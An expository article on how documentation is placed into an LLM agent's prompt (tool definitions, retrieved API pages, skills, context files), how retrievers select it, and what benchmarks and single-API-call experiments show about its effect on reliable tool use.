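# Retrieved documentation in an agent's prompt and its effect on reliable tool use

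## How documentation reaches an agent's prompt

A language model reads and writes text. Developers let it take actions, such as booking a meeting or querying a database, by connecting it to tools, which are functions in other software that run when the model writes a request in the correct format. The format varies by tool, and for most tools the model gets it mainly from documentation in its prompt, the text it receives before it writes. Documentation injection means placing documentation in the prompt. The documentation may be two lines about one function, a manual page a search engine just found, or a folder of instructions for a whole type of work. Developers add it to make agents more reliable. This often works, but sometimes it has no effect, and in some experiments it has made agents perform worse.

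### Agents, tool calls and one missing sentence

An agent is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model writes a request for a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes again, until it gives an answer instead of requesting another tool. Nobody scripts the sequence in advance. By default, the model decides on each turn whether to call a tool or reply directly, according to *Tool use with Claude*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

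A tool call consists of the tool's name and a value for each of its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled values. The model cannot see the tool's code. If the tool was not in its training data, the model relies almost entirely on the tool definition, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. The same core fields appear in the *Tools* chapter (2026) of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Servers can add other fields, such as a schema for the tool's output.

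Here is an invented example. A parcel carrier numbers the parcels at each depot from 1 every morning, so it takes a depot, a number and a date together to identify one parcel. The carrier's lookup tool has this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "parcel_lookup",
  "description": "Returns the delivery status of a parcel.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "depot": {"type": "string", "description": "Depot that sent the parcel"},
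      "parcel_number": {"type": "integer", "description": "Number on the label"},
      "dispatch_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Day the parcel left the depot"}
    },
    "required": ["depot", "parcel_number", "dispatch_date"]
  }
}
```

The carrier's server expects dates with the day first, as DD-MM-YYYY, and the definition lacks a sentence to that effect. A customer asks about parcel 118, which left Leeds on 3 April 2026. The correct call is this one:

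```json
{"name": "parcel_lookup",
 "arguments": {"depot": "Leeds", "parcel_number": 118, "dispatch_date": "03-04-2026"}}
```

Without the missing sentence the agent has to guess, and the year-first format that programmers favour is a natural guess:

```json
{"name": "parcel_lookup",
 "arguments": {"depot": "Leeds", "parcel_number": 118, "dispatch_date": "2026-04-03"}}
```

The server rejects this call and returns an error. The Model Context Protocol classifies a date in the wrong format under "tool execution errors", which the harness should return to the model so it can correct the call and retry. (An unknown tool name is a protocol error, which models recover from less often.) If the error message gives the expected format, it serves as documentation after the failed call, and the agent loses only one turn.

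The American order does more damage, because the server reads "04-03-2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April. Another parcel 118 left Leeds on 4 March, so the server returns that parcel's status, "delivered", and the agent reports it to a customer whose own parcel is still in a van. This is a silent failure, a wrong result with no error, refusal or retry in the record to reveal it.

A stricter schema would only partly prevent this. A schema can contain a pattern that requires two digits, two digits and four digits, and Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a strict mode that guarantees the model's arguments follow the schema. That rules out the year-first date, but the model could still send 4 March instead of 3 April, because both fit the pattern. Only prose or an example can specify which pair of digits is the day. Such facts also seem to cause silent failures in real services. *Experience Rot*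 (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of production APIs (an API is the set of requests that a service accepts) in which 44 of 61 constraints that appeared only in prose failed silently, compared with none of 111 that a machine could check.

### How the harness assembles the prompt

The model receives all its material as one long text, which the harness puts together again for every turn of the loop.

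An agent's prompt begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as the agent's role and the rules it must follow. Tool definitions usually go there too. Anthropic's service combines the tools and system prompt that a developer supplies separately into a single system prompt. This contains, in order, a fixed opening, rules for formatting calls, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt, and some tool settings. Microsoft describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models and notes that function descriptions count toward the model's token limit (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and add to the cost of each request.

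With MCP, the harness gets the definitions by requesting each server's current list of tools. That list may change, and a server that supports change notices should send one to every subscribed client. Under the standard, servers should also keep the tools in a stable order, so that the harness can cache the list and model providers can reuse their computation for the unchanged start of a prompt.

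Retrieved passages come next, where the harness uses them. A retriever searches a collection of documents with the task as its query, and the harness pastes the few highest-ranked passages into the prompt. The text is seldom inserted unedited. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, worked with machine-readable specifications of web services, the longest of them over 76,000 lines. They made each passage cover exactly one endpoint (a web address together with the type of request it accepts), because a parameter's description is useless to a model that cannot tell which endpoint it belongs to. They copied shared material, such as security settings, into every passage. The usual formats, JSON and YAML, wasted tokens on indentation and repeated labels, so they devised a more compact one. They also cut off text beyond a length limit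 and visibly marked the cut.

Any of these steps can determine whether the agent receives the sentence it needs. Suppose the carrier's manual gives the day-first rule only on a general page about conventions, not on the page for parcel lookup. A passage that covers only the lookup endpoint will then lack the rule, however well the retriever works, unless someone copied the rule into it beforehand.

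The task message, which is the user's current request, follows. In a longer conversation, earlier turns, including their tool calls and results, sit between the system prompt and this message, and new results are added after it as the loop runs. Earlier turns serve as unofficial documentation because a successful call is an example of how to write the next one. They are also the part of the prompt most likely to be lost. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the longest text the model can process at once, the harness has to shorten it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may be gone, and that instruction files in subdirectories return only when the agent next opens a file in that subdirectory.

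### Kinds of text and modes of delivery

The studies of documentation injection use five kinds of text, which differ in how much they cover and how they get into the prompt.

| Kind of text | Covers | What it might hold in the parcel case | Usual delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | One tool | The JSON definition above | Always present |
| API reference page | One endpoint or function, in full | Every argument, the error codes, the date format with an example | Fetched on demand |
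| Interface note | A quirk or two of an interface | "Dates are day first" | Either |
| Skill | A class of tasks | Steps for handling a lost-parcel claim, with a script that formats dates | Name and summary always present, the rest on demand |
| Context file | One code repository | How to run the tests for the carrier's software | Always present |

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DOCSCHISEL* that, compared with documentation for human programmers, documentation for agents puts less emphasis on a general understanding of an API and more on conditions of use, the meaning of parameters, constraints on calls and how to interpret outputs. From 14 collections of tools, they identified 17 kinds of information that a tool's documentation may contain, from the tool's name and purpose to default values and usage examples. Which of these help an agent has to be tested by experiment.

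A model can write its own interface notes. Claude Code keeps a memory file in which the model records commands and debugging lessons from its sessions, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it at the start of each new session. People usually write context files, or at least review them. Claude Code's context file is CLAUDE.md, and many other coding agents read AGENTS.md, which a CLAUDE.md can import. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message directly after the system prompt, which matters for experiments that vary the position of the text. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* recommends filling the file with commands, conventions and known traps, keeping it under roughly 200 lines, and leaving out full API documentation, since the agent can read the code. It also says that outdated instructions are worse than none. This is a vendor's advice rather than a measured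 result, but others have since tested the idea.

Skills mix the two modes. A skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, and Agent Skills' *Specification* describes three stages of loading. At startup, the harness loads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each. It loads the body of SKILL.md, ideally under 5,000 tokens, when the agent activates the skill, and loads any other files only when the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model opens only when it needs to fill in a form. Tool definitions can also be loaded on demand. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a tool search for developers with many functions, which defers loading rarely used tools until the model needs them.

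Documentation that is always in the prompt is certain to reach the agent, but it takes up room on every turn and competes for influence with everything else there. (With caching, sending the same text again within about five minutes costs much less.) Documentation fetched on demand can be any length, but something has to trigger the fetch. This is automatic when the harness runs a retriever before the first turn. When the agent must search the manual or open a file itself, it first has to notice that it lacks something, and this is a real weakness. An agent that writes "04-03-2026" and receives a plausible answer rather than an error has no reason to look up the date format.

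Much of the best evidence on injected text comes from studies of skills, whose results bear on documentation but do not isolate its effect. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs the same tasks with and without skills, defines a skill as guidance on how to do a class of tasks. The definition excludes tool documentation, because it describes capabilities rather than procedures, and retrieved passages, which the paper treats as factual. But Li, Chen and colleagues concede that the boundary is not absolute, and the skill format reserves a folder for reference documentation, which skills in the benchmark may include. For the current version of *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited the ten tasks that gained most from skills. The recurring ingredients included quirks of data parsing and constraints on file formats, the kind of fact that the parcel tool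 lacks. Skills also reach the model by the same route as other injected text and take up the same limited space. However, scripts and procedures arrive in the same folder as the reference material, so its contribution cannot be separated from the total gain.

### What counts as reliable

The most common measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that pass a fixed test. Li and colleagues run each task several times, then average the results within each task and across tasks, so that every task has equal weight. The baseline for comparison is the same agent's pass rate on the same task without the injected text. A careful study adds a length-matched control, an irrelevant text of equal length, because injected text lengthens the prompt, which may itself affect the pass rate. SkillsBench has no such control and acknowledges this as a gap.

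A pass rate doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Two agents might each pass half of all attempts, but one always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they can't predict whether the second will succeed on any of them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore measures consistency by how often all of *k* repeated trials succeed. With three trials, the first agent scores 50% and the second 12.5%, or 0.5³. Even an agent that succeeds nine times in ten, independently each time, gets through eight runs without a failure only 43% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds consistency in the path an agent takes, which matters to auditors, and in the resources it uses, which matters for budgeting.

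Cost per correct task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. Documentation can change both. If it raises the pass rate from 50% to 60%, it lowers the cost per correct task as long as it adds less than 20% to the cost of an attempt. It may even make attempts cheaper by preventing a few failed calls. The price per token is a poor guide to cost per correct task. Li and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, read 2.3 times as many input tokens per task as the larger Gemini 3 Pro but still cost 44% less.

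None of these figures separates failures the agent reports from silent ones, and for many uses that distinction matters most. An agent that gives up on one parcel in five and admits it may well be preferable to one that misinforms one customer in ten. To count silent failures, a tester has to check what happened rather than rely on the agent's closing message. Xu and colleagues do this with a program that inspects the stored state after each task.

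### A short history

Researchers first added retrieved text to prompts to help models answer questions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Patrick Lewis and colleagues paired a text generator with a retriever that searched Wikipedia, so the model did not have to rely only on what it had memorised. Shuyan Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to programming in *DocPrompting* (2022). Their system looked up relevant documentation before writing Python code or shell commands, because software libraries keep adding functions that no training set contains.

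Developers had mostly taught models to use tools through demonstrations, which are worked examples in the prompt. In 2023, *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, by Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues, found that documentation alone could match them. That same year, *Gorilla*, by Shishir Patil and colleagues, trained a model to write API calls with retrieved documentation already in the prompt, in the hope that it would keep up when the documentation changed. *ToolLLM*, by Yujia Qin and colleagues, also from 2023, trained a retriever to choose among thousands of web services. The tool collections from *Gorilla* and *ToolLLM* are still in use, and Lu and colleagues count 1,645 tools in the first and 16,464 in the second. But all three studies used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their results don't show how much a current agent gains from a manual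 page.

After that, the main change was in packaging. Until late 2024, each connection between a model and a data source needed its own custom code. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed a common standard to replace it. Skills followed in October 2025, and Anthropic made their format an open standard too on 18 December. A snapshot in January 2026 held about 37,000 skills. By that spring, Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills, including duplicates between sources.

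## How retrieval chooses the text, and when adding it should pay

No prompt can hold two million skills, and sending a hundred tool definitions with every request soon becomes expensive, so a retriever selects a few texts for each task. It scores every passage in the collection with a fast method and keeps the best ones, which many systems then reorder with a slower method. The agent rarely uses anything outside this selection. Zhang, Surana and colleagues at Apple found in *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) that, with a registry of 46,984 APIs, the planning model took at least 96% of the tools it named from the handful the retriever had supplied.

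### From documents to a ranked list

Documentation has to be cut into passages before it can be searched. Tool definitions need little cutting because most are already short. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 43,215 tool documents in a benchmark called ToolRet. They average 175 tokens, about the length of the passages into which search systems usually cut Wikipedia. Manuals are harder to cut because a long passage can bury the relevant sentence in text that affects the retriever's score and takes up room in the prompt, while a short passage may omit a rule that applies to it, like the day-first rule on the parcel carrier's page of conventions. The choice of fields to search also affects which tools an agent finds. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, its search covers the names and descriptions of both tools and their arguments, so a well-described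 argument can help an agent find a tool as well as call it.

Keyword scoring is the oldest method still in wide use. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a value for each query word that occurs in the passage:

```
value of a word = rarity × n × (k + 1) / (n + k × (1 − m + m × L))
```

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length, and rarity is a weight that is high for words found in few passages. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) uses *k* = 1.5 and *m* = 0.75. With these settings, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds exactly its rarity to the passage's score. Four occurrences add only 1.82 times as much, and a single occurrence in a passage twice the average length adds 0.69 times as much. BM25 needs no training and works well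 for exact names, such as an error code. It fails when the user and the documentation use different words. For example, "Has my package arrived yet?" shares no word with "Returns the delivery status of a parcel", so the parcel tool scores zero.

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Package" and "parcel" have similar vectors, so a search for one can find text that uses the other. But two endpoints of the same service may also have similar vectors, even if one tracks parcels and the other cancels them, so the retriever may return the wrong one.

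A reranker can sometimes separate such pairs. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage together and returns a relevance score. It has to run once for every passage, so systems use it only on the top candidates. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, describe a pipeline at their company, Arcade, which runs tool calls for other firms' agents. The pipeline merges BM25 and embedding scores over a catalogue of about 8,200 tools, then uses a cross-encoder to reorder the top of the list. The median ranking takes 131 milliseconds, and the cross-encoder accounts for about half of that.

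### How often retrieval finds the right tools

ToolRet has 7,615 requests, each labelled with the tools it needs. Researchers usually score the first ten results. Recall is the share of the needed tools that appear in those ten, and completeness is the share of requests for which every needed tool appears. A third score, nDCG, also rises when the needed tools rank higher, and a perfect score is 100.

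The best embedding model that Shi and colleagues tested, NV-Embed-v1, reached an nDCG of 33.8 and a completeness of 32%, compared with 22% for BM25. They blame the low scores partly on the requests sharing far fewer words with the tool documents than queries share with passages in ordinary search benchmarks. The best reranker raised completeness only to 34%, and another, MonoT5, lowered nDCG to 28.9. NV-Embed-v1's completeness rose to 43% when each request included a sentence describing the kind of tool wanted, but GPT-4o wrote those sentences to fit the target tools, and a live system doesn't have that help.

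Scores have risen since, partly because of fairer marking. ToolRet accepts one set of tools per request, although large catalogues contain many tools that do the same job. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, used language models to identify the equivalents and found an average of 5.3 valid sets per request. Counting these as correct raised the nDCG of eight general retrievers by 5 to 7 points and removed between 30% and 47% of the reported benefit of training a retriever on tool data. Even then, no retriever that searched with the original request exceeded 73% completeness for code functions or 42% for web APIs.

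Arcade's pipeline reached 45% on ToolRet, compared with 29% for BM25 in the same set-up. Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable, because BM25's average recall was 33% in Arcade's set-up and 28% in the original one. Partee and colleagues therefore compare each system with the BM25 score from its own set-up. On that basis, Arcade's recall is 57% higher than BM25's, and that of Microsoft's Foundry tool search is 49% higher.

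More than half of ToolRet's requests need only one tool, so overall scores hide how badly retrieval does on the others. Zhang ran five retrievers on the benchmark, searching only the tools from each request's source dataset, which is easier than searching all of them. The retrievers found every tool needed for 58% to 67% of requests that need one tool and 8% to 17% of those that need four or more. For the larger requests, one embedding model found 46% of the tools but found all of them only 13% of the time.

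An agent usually fails when it lacks a tool it needs. Zhang also ran an agent on 60 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and let it call only the 16 APIs that a retriever had ranked highest. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which those 16 included everything it needed, but on only 2 of the other 39. When given exactly the right APIs, it completed 26 of those 39. The agent could not search again in the retrieval test, so the test shows the effect of a missing tool at its worst. The retriever had been trained on 90 labelled requests. An untrained alternative, in which a language model works through the catalogue, found complete sets about as often (30% of requests, against 33% for the trained retriever) but took about five minutes and 31 model calls per request.

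The wording of the query also matters. The Apple team compared searching with the user's own request and searching with a plan, in which the model first invents descriptions of tools that would help. For single-tool requests, the original wording found 37% of the needed APIs in the top five, and the plan found 29%. The request "latest news about crime in Germany" closely matches the name of the right tool, German Police and Crime News Live, while the invented name `news_article_search_api` leaves out both crime and Germany. For requests that need several tools from one category, the plan did better, finding 19% against 14% for the original wording, because each invented tool searches for a different part of the job. Planning first also roughly doubled the number of tokens used. Similarity scores did not help identify mistakes, since the invented tools' correct matches in the single-tool tests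 averaged 0.874 and their incorrect ones 0.872.

Small catalogues are much easier to search. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a hit rate of 97.1% with three results per search, in a catalogue of 121 tools from five MCP servers. The retriever in Gan and Sun's *RAG-MCP* (2025) matches the request to a whole server and, according to *MCP-Zero* (2025), passes the model all of that server's tools. This cut the prompt by more than half and raised the accuracy of tool selection from 14% to 43%.

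### Letting the agent search

In most of these systems, retrieval happens before the agent starts work. In Arcade's, the agent calls the search as a tool, and the large laboratories have offered this too since late 2025. In Anthropic's version, the developer sends every tool definition but marks most as deferred, and the service leaves those out of the prompt. The model initially sees only the search tool and a few tools in constant use. To find another tool, it writes a query, either in plain language for BM25 or as a regular expression (a pattern of characters to match). The service returns three to five tools and adds their full definitions at that point in the conversation. Because the start of the prompt stays the same, its cached computation can be reused. OpenAI's tool search has a variant in which the developer's own application does the lookup, and GitHub has built a similar tool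 into its command-line agent.

According to Anthropic, models begin to choose badly when they have 30 to 50 tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* covers 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Partee and colleagues compared Arcade's search with a fixed list of 100 tools in paired runs of office workflows.

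| Test | Model | Change in tokens with search | Success without search | Success with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | About −85% in a typical set-up | 49% | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About −85% in a typical set-up | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | −47% | Same | Same |
| Partee and colleagues, 2026 | gpt-5.6-luna | −17% (input only) | 273 of 327 | 276 of 327 |
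| Partee and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | −40% (input only) | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |

The gain in accuracy is large for the oldest model and absent for the three newest. The tests differ too much to prove a trend, but they suggest that recent models can pick a tool from a long list without much help, and that search now mainly saves money. The 40% saving may not come from search alone, because Arcade's gateway also kept large tool results out of the conversation in those runs, but not in the runs with the fixed list.

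Savings depend on how often the agent searches, because each search adds a turn that resends the whole conversation. With gpt-5.6-luna, workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input than with the fixed list, and those with three searches used 32% more. For short lookups in catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, search increased input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools.

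Search also has to find the tool. Arcade tested Anthropic's tool search on about 4,000 tools and measured roughly 60% retrieval accuracy. Searching for "send an email" did not return `Gmail_SendEmail`. Arcade sells a competing product, but the example is easy to check. In Arcade's own system, the first search returned every necessary tool in 304 of 327 sessions. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 calls it missed to the ranking. In most of the other cases, the agent had not asked for the tool.

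Anthropic lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's definition, which raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in its internal tests. But its tool search does not work with these samples, so a carrier that defers the parcel lookup tool has to state the day-first rule in the description instead.

### Scoring a context by the outcome of the task

A text can be about the right subject and still make the agent do worse. *SkillsInjector* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind SkillsBench) therefore scores a skill's value for a task as the agent's success rate with the skill minus its success rate without it.

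Their main example comes from tau2-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. A customer wants to cancel a flight because it falls on a friend's birthday. The insurance covers only health and weather, so the agent should refuse. With no skill added, it refused in three of five runs, a success rate of 0.60. The library held 82 skills on airline policy, and adding a single one changed the rate by between −0.20 and +0.40. A skill for modifying flight insurance, which shares the word "insurance" with the customer's request, was among the worst at −0.20. Four others, including one on eligibility for cancellation, scored +0.40. Over five runs, −0.20 is one extra failure, so the individual values are rough, but the spread between best and worst is harder to attribute to chance.

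Running every skill on every new task is impractical, since testing 82 skills five times each would take 410 runs for this customer alone. SkillsInjector instead trains a small neural network on measured values from past tasks to predict each skill's value from its description and the text of the new task. The harness injects every skill whose predicted value is above a threshold, so it may inject none. A second model rewrites the chosen descriptions so that they don't overlap. In the birthday case, the four useful skills scored between 0.81 and 0.94, and the insurance skill scored 0.39, below the threshold.

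Li and colleagues compared this with other ways of filling the prompt, using open Qwen models as agents. The pass rates below are averages over three tau2-bench domains, a subset of SkillsBench, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

| Skills in the prompt | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40.2% |
| One at random | 42.6% |
| The whole library | 24.8% |
| Chosen by BM25 | 46.7% |
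| Chosen by embedding similarity | 48.5% |
| Chosen by the agent's own model | 49.7% |
| Graph of Skills, the best earlier method | 53.6% |
| SkillsInjector | 58.7% |

Ordinary retrieval works better than giving the agent no skills or all of them, so similarity is a useful but limited guide. Using a larger embedding model in SkillsInjector did not improve results, which suggests that the gain comes from training on outcomes. The need for this training is also the method's main drawback, since a developer must first have many tasks with a reliable test of success.

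### When a page is worth adding

A simple model shows when retrieval should pay. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the studies above. Let *q* be the agent's success rate without documentation, *a* its rate with the right page, *b* its rate with a wrong page, and *h* the chance that the retriever returns the right page. Then

```
gain = h·a + (1 − h)·b − q
     = h·(a − q) − (1 − h)·(q − b)
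```

The second line separates what right pages add from what wrong pages cost. If *a* is greater than *b*, the gain is zero at the break-even point

```
h* = (q − b) / (a − b)
```

and positive for any better retriever. Here are three cases with a retriever that is right 70% of the time.

| Case | *q* | *a* | *b* | Gain at *h* = 0.7 | Break-even *h** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.67 |
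| Unfamiliar tool | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.08 |
| Agent lacks the skill | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.001 | 0.71 |

With the familiar tool, the right page adds 5 points and a wrong one takes away 10, so the retriever has to be right twice as often as it is wrong for the gains to offset the losses. The best retriever in Zhang's ToolRet runs reached 67% on single-tool requests, but it had to return ten results to do so. With the unfamiliar tool, a wrong page can do little harm, so even a retriever that is right one time in ten helps.

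In the last case, the agent fails for a reason that documentation can't fix. It may know how to call the parcel tool but be unable to work out from forty scan records where a parcel went missing. The right page then barely helps, so *a* stays close to *q* and the break-even point rises towards 1. A low success rate alone is therefore not enough reason to add documentation. Developers also need to know whether the agent lacks information or ability, and experiments on single API calls can help determine this by measuring *q* and *a* directly.

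The birthday task is a rough real example. There, *q* is 0.60, a good skill scores 1.00 and the insurance skill scores 0.40, so the break-even point is 0.33.

For tool definitions, *q* should instead mean the success rate with the whole catalogue in the prompt. That is the realistic alternative to retrieval, because an agent can't call a tool it has no definition for. In Anthropic's tests, *q* was 49% for Claude Opus 4. For GPT-5.4, *q* already equalled the success rate with search, so search could only improve the cost.

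The value of *b* depends on how convincing the wrong page is. When retrieval missed completely in the Apple experiment, the planning model chose wrong tools about 70% of the time. On requests for several tools from one category, the model declined to choose after 47% of complete misses when the search used the user's own words, but after only 27% when it used invented tools. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a missed search with the user's words tends to return obviously unrelated tools, while one with invented tools returns plausible ones. A better search method may therefore do more harm when it does miss.

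The model doesn't account for length or cost. Retrievers usually return several passages, so the prompt gets right and wrong pages together, and the drop from 40% to 25% with a whole skill library shows how much harm quantity alone can do. The familiar tool's gain from 0.900 to 0.905 lowers the cost per correct task only if the page adds less than 0.6% to the cost of an attempt, and few pages would add so little.

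A single success rate also doesn't show how a text changes an agent's behaviour over many steps. An agent with a wrong page may notice and search again, or it may carry the error through the rest of the task. Even helpful text can lengthen the task. In the airline tests, Li and colleagues counted an average of 25 messages per task without skills and 37 with well-chosen skills in their original wording, while the pass rate rose from 38% to 55%. Rewriting the descriptions to remove the overlap cut the average to 29 messages and raised the pass rate to 60%.

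## Experiments on single API calls

Whether a page is worth adding depends on how often the agent succeeds without it, with it, and with a wrong page in its place. These rates are easiest to measure on tasks that need only one API call. A researcher asks a model for a line or a short piece of code, checks the result, and repeats the request with documentation in the prompt. The model works without a loop or retries, so little besides the documentation can change the outcome. The tasks are otherwise simple, and their difficulty comes mostly from the API being unfamiliar, either because it was rare in the model's training data or because it has changed since training.

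### Rare and common APIs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, tested models on 1,017 functions from four lesser-known Python libraries: Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. Fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub import each of them, while more than five million import Pandas, the popular library used for comparison. In each task, the model saw a few lines of code and the program's intended output, and had to write the missing call. For example, one program defines the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and should produce [5, 7, 9], so the answer is a call to Ivy's `add` function. The researchers ran each completed program and compared its output with the intended output.

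GPT-4o mini and three open coding models did the tasks without documentation, with the five pages that BM25 ranked highest, and with only the page for the right function. For Ibis, their average pass rate was 19% without documentation, 57% with BM25's pages and 74% with the right page. For Pandas, the figures were 56%, 80% and 91%. Documentation helped more with Ibis, which the models knew less well. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, BM25's pages turned 45% of all tasks on the four lesser-known libraries from failures into passes, and only about 4% from passes into failures.

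These gains are upper limits, because Chen and colleagues built each task from the example on the function's page and left that example there. In a separate test on 133 Ivy functions, they put a different example on the page. Providing the right page still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's pass rate from 56% to 83%, so copying the answer can't explain the whole benefit. The format also made retrieval easy, since BM25 could match the code in the task to the code in the example. When requests for Polars code were written in ordinary language, BM25 found the right page for only 31% of them, but the pages it retrieved still raised the average pass rate from 21% to 43%.

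An older experiment shows how frequent retrieval failures affect calls to an API that the model has already learned. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 tasks that each require one call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The paper classes an API as rare if it occurs at most 10 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, and as common if it occurs more than 100 times.

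The model first writes a draft call, which is used as the search query. The software then puts the retrieved documentation above the original prompt, and the model writes the call again. The researchers controlled retrieval quality by fixing how often the results included the right page. A call counts as valid if its arguments fit the API's signature, the list of arguments the API requires and allows. The table gives the share of valid calls when the retriever returned one page per search and that page was the right one half the time.

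| Model | APIs | No documentation | Retrieval for every task | Selective retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | Rare | 24.7% | 49.4% | 46.4% |
| StarCoder2-15B | Common | 88.8% | 69.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | Rare | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | Common | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |

Retrieving documentation for every task made GPT-4o much worse at calls it could already write. If the right pages left its 94% success rate on common APIs unchanged, its success rate with a wrong page must have been about 16%. The wrong pages were plausible because BM25 chose them for their similarity to the model's draft. The prompt also told the model to use the page as a reference, and GPT-4o may have treated this as a requirement. The smaller StarCoder2-3B improved on rare APIs even with poor retrieval, but on common APIs the retriever had to be right more than 80% of the time for the model to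 match its score without retrieval.

Selective retrieval avoids most of this damage by checking the model's draft call first. The software retrieves documentation and has the model write a second call if the draft names an API that doesn't exist, or if the model gave any token in the API's name a probability below 0.8. Otherwise, the draft is the final answer. The probability check is necessary because a draft can name a real API that is wrong for the task. With both checks, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of common APIs and 51% of rare ones. Its overall rate of valid calls was 66% without documentation, 51% with retrieval for every task and 75% with selective retrieval. But the method needs access to the model's token probabilities.

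Jain and colleagues also compared five forms of documentation, using StarCoder2-3B and always supplying the right API.

| Documentation | Average tokens added | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.8% |
| API name | 36 | 52.7% |
| Description | 79 | 53.2% |
| Name and argument list | 53 | 86.8% |
| Description and argument list | 95 | 87.1% |
| Full page | 685 | 88.8% |

The argument list alone gives nearly all of the improvement that the full page does, at a small fraction of the length. But the test checks only whether a call fits the signature, so a parcel lookup with the day and month reversed would count as valid. This favours a text that states the signature.

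### Errors that remain with the right page

Chen and colleagues executed the code, so they could catch wrong values as well as wrong arguments. When BM25 returned the right page among its five and the model still failed, the model had usually picked a function from one of the other four. One task required the Polars function `starts_with`, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose `ends_with`, whose page BM25 had also returned. The model succeeded when it was given only the `starts_with` page.

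Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, found the same weakness on 1,670 tasks that require new or changed functions. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did worse with five retrieved texts than with the target function's text alone, even when the five included it. A retriever's recall therefore overstates how much help the model gets. The size of the effect in stronger models is uncertain because all six models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

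Other errors persisted when the right page was the only one in the prompt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite added an unwanted `min_periods=1` to an otherwise correct call. None of the four models could use `ewm_std`, a Polars function with eight parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B set the wrong parameter, although the example on the page showed the right one. Models also copied examples too closely. One Ivy task required the setting "SAME", but the model used "VALID", as in the page's only example. It answered correctly after Chen and colleagues added four examples, two with each setting.

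Maninger and colleagues tested retrieved documentation on 395 requests to the web APIs of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Their retriever returned five passages per task, which included the right endpoint 95% of the time. On average, retrieval raised the share of correct calls from 13% to 22% when the models had to write the whole call, but it made almost no difference when the prompt already contained the endpoint and they only had to fill in the arguments.

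The passages reduced invented arguments, by 60% in the arguments-only version. But the models also began to include valid, optional arguments that the task did not call for. Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that formats responses for human readers, applies to every endpoint and so appeared in every Asana passage. Many models added it to their calls. Maninger and colleagues suspect that models treat retrieved text as implicit guidance and use as much of it as possible.

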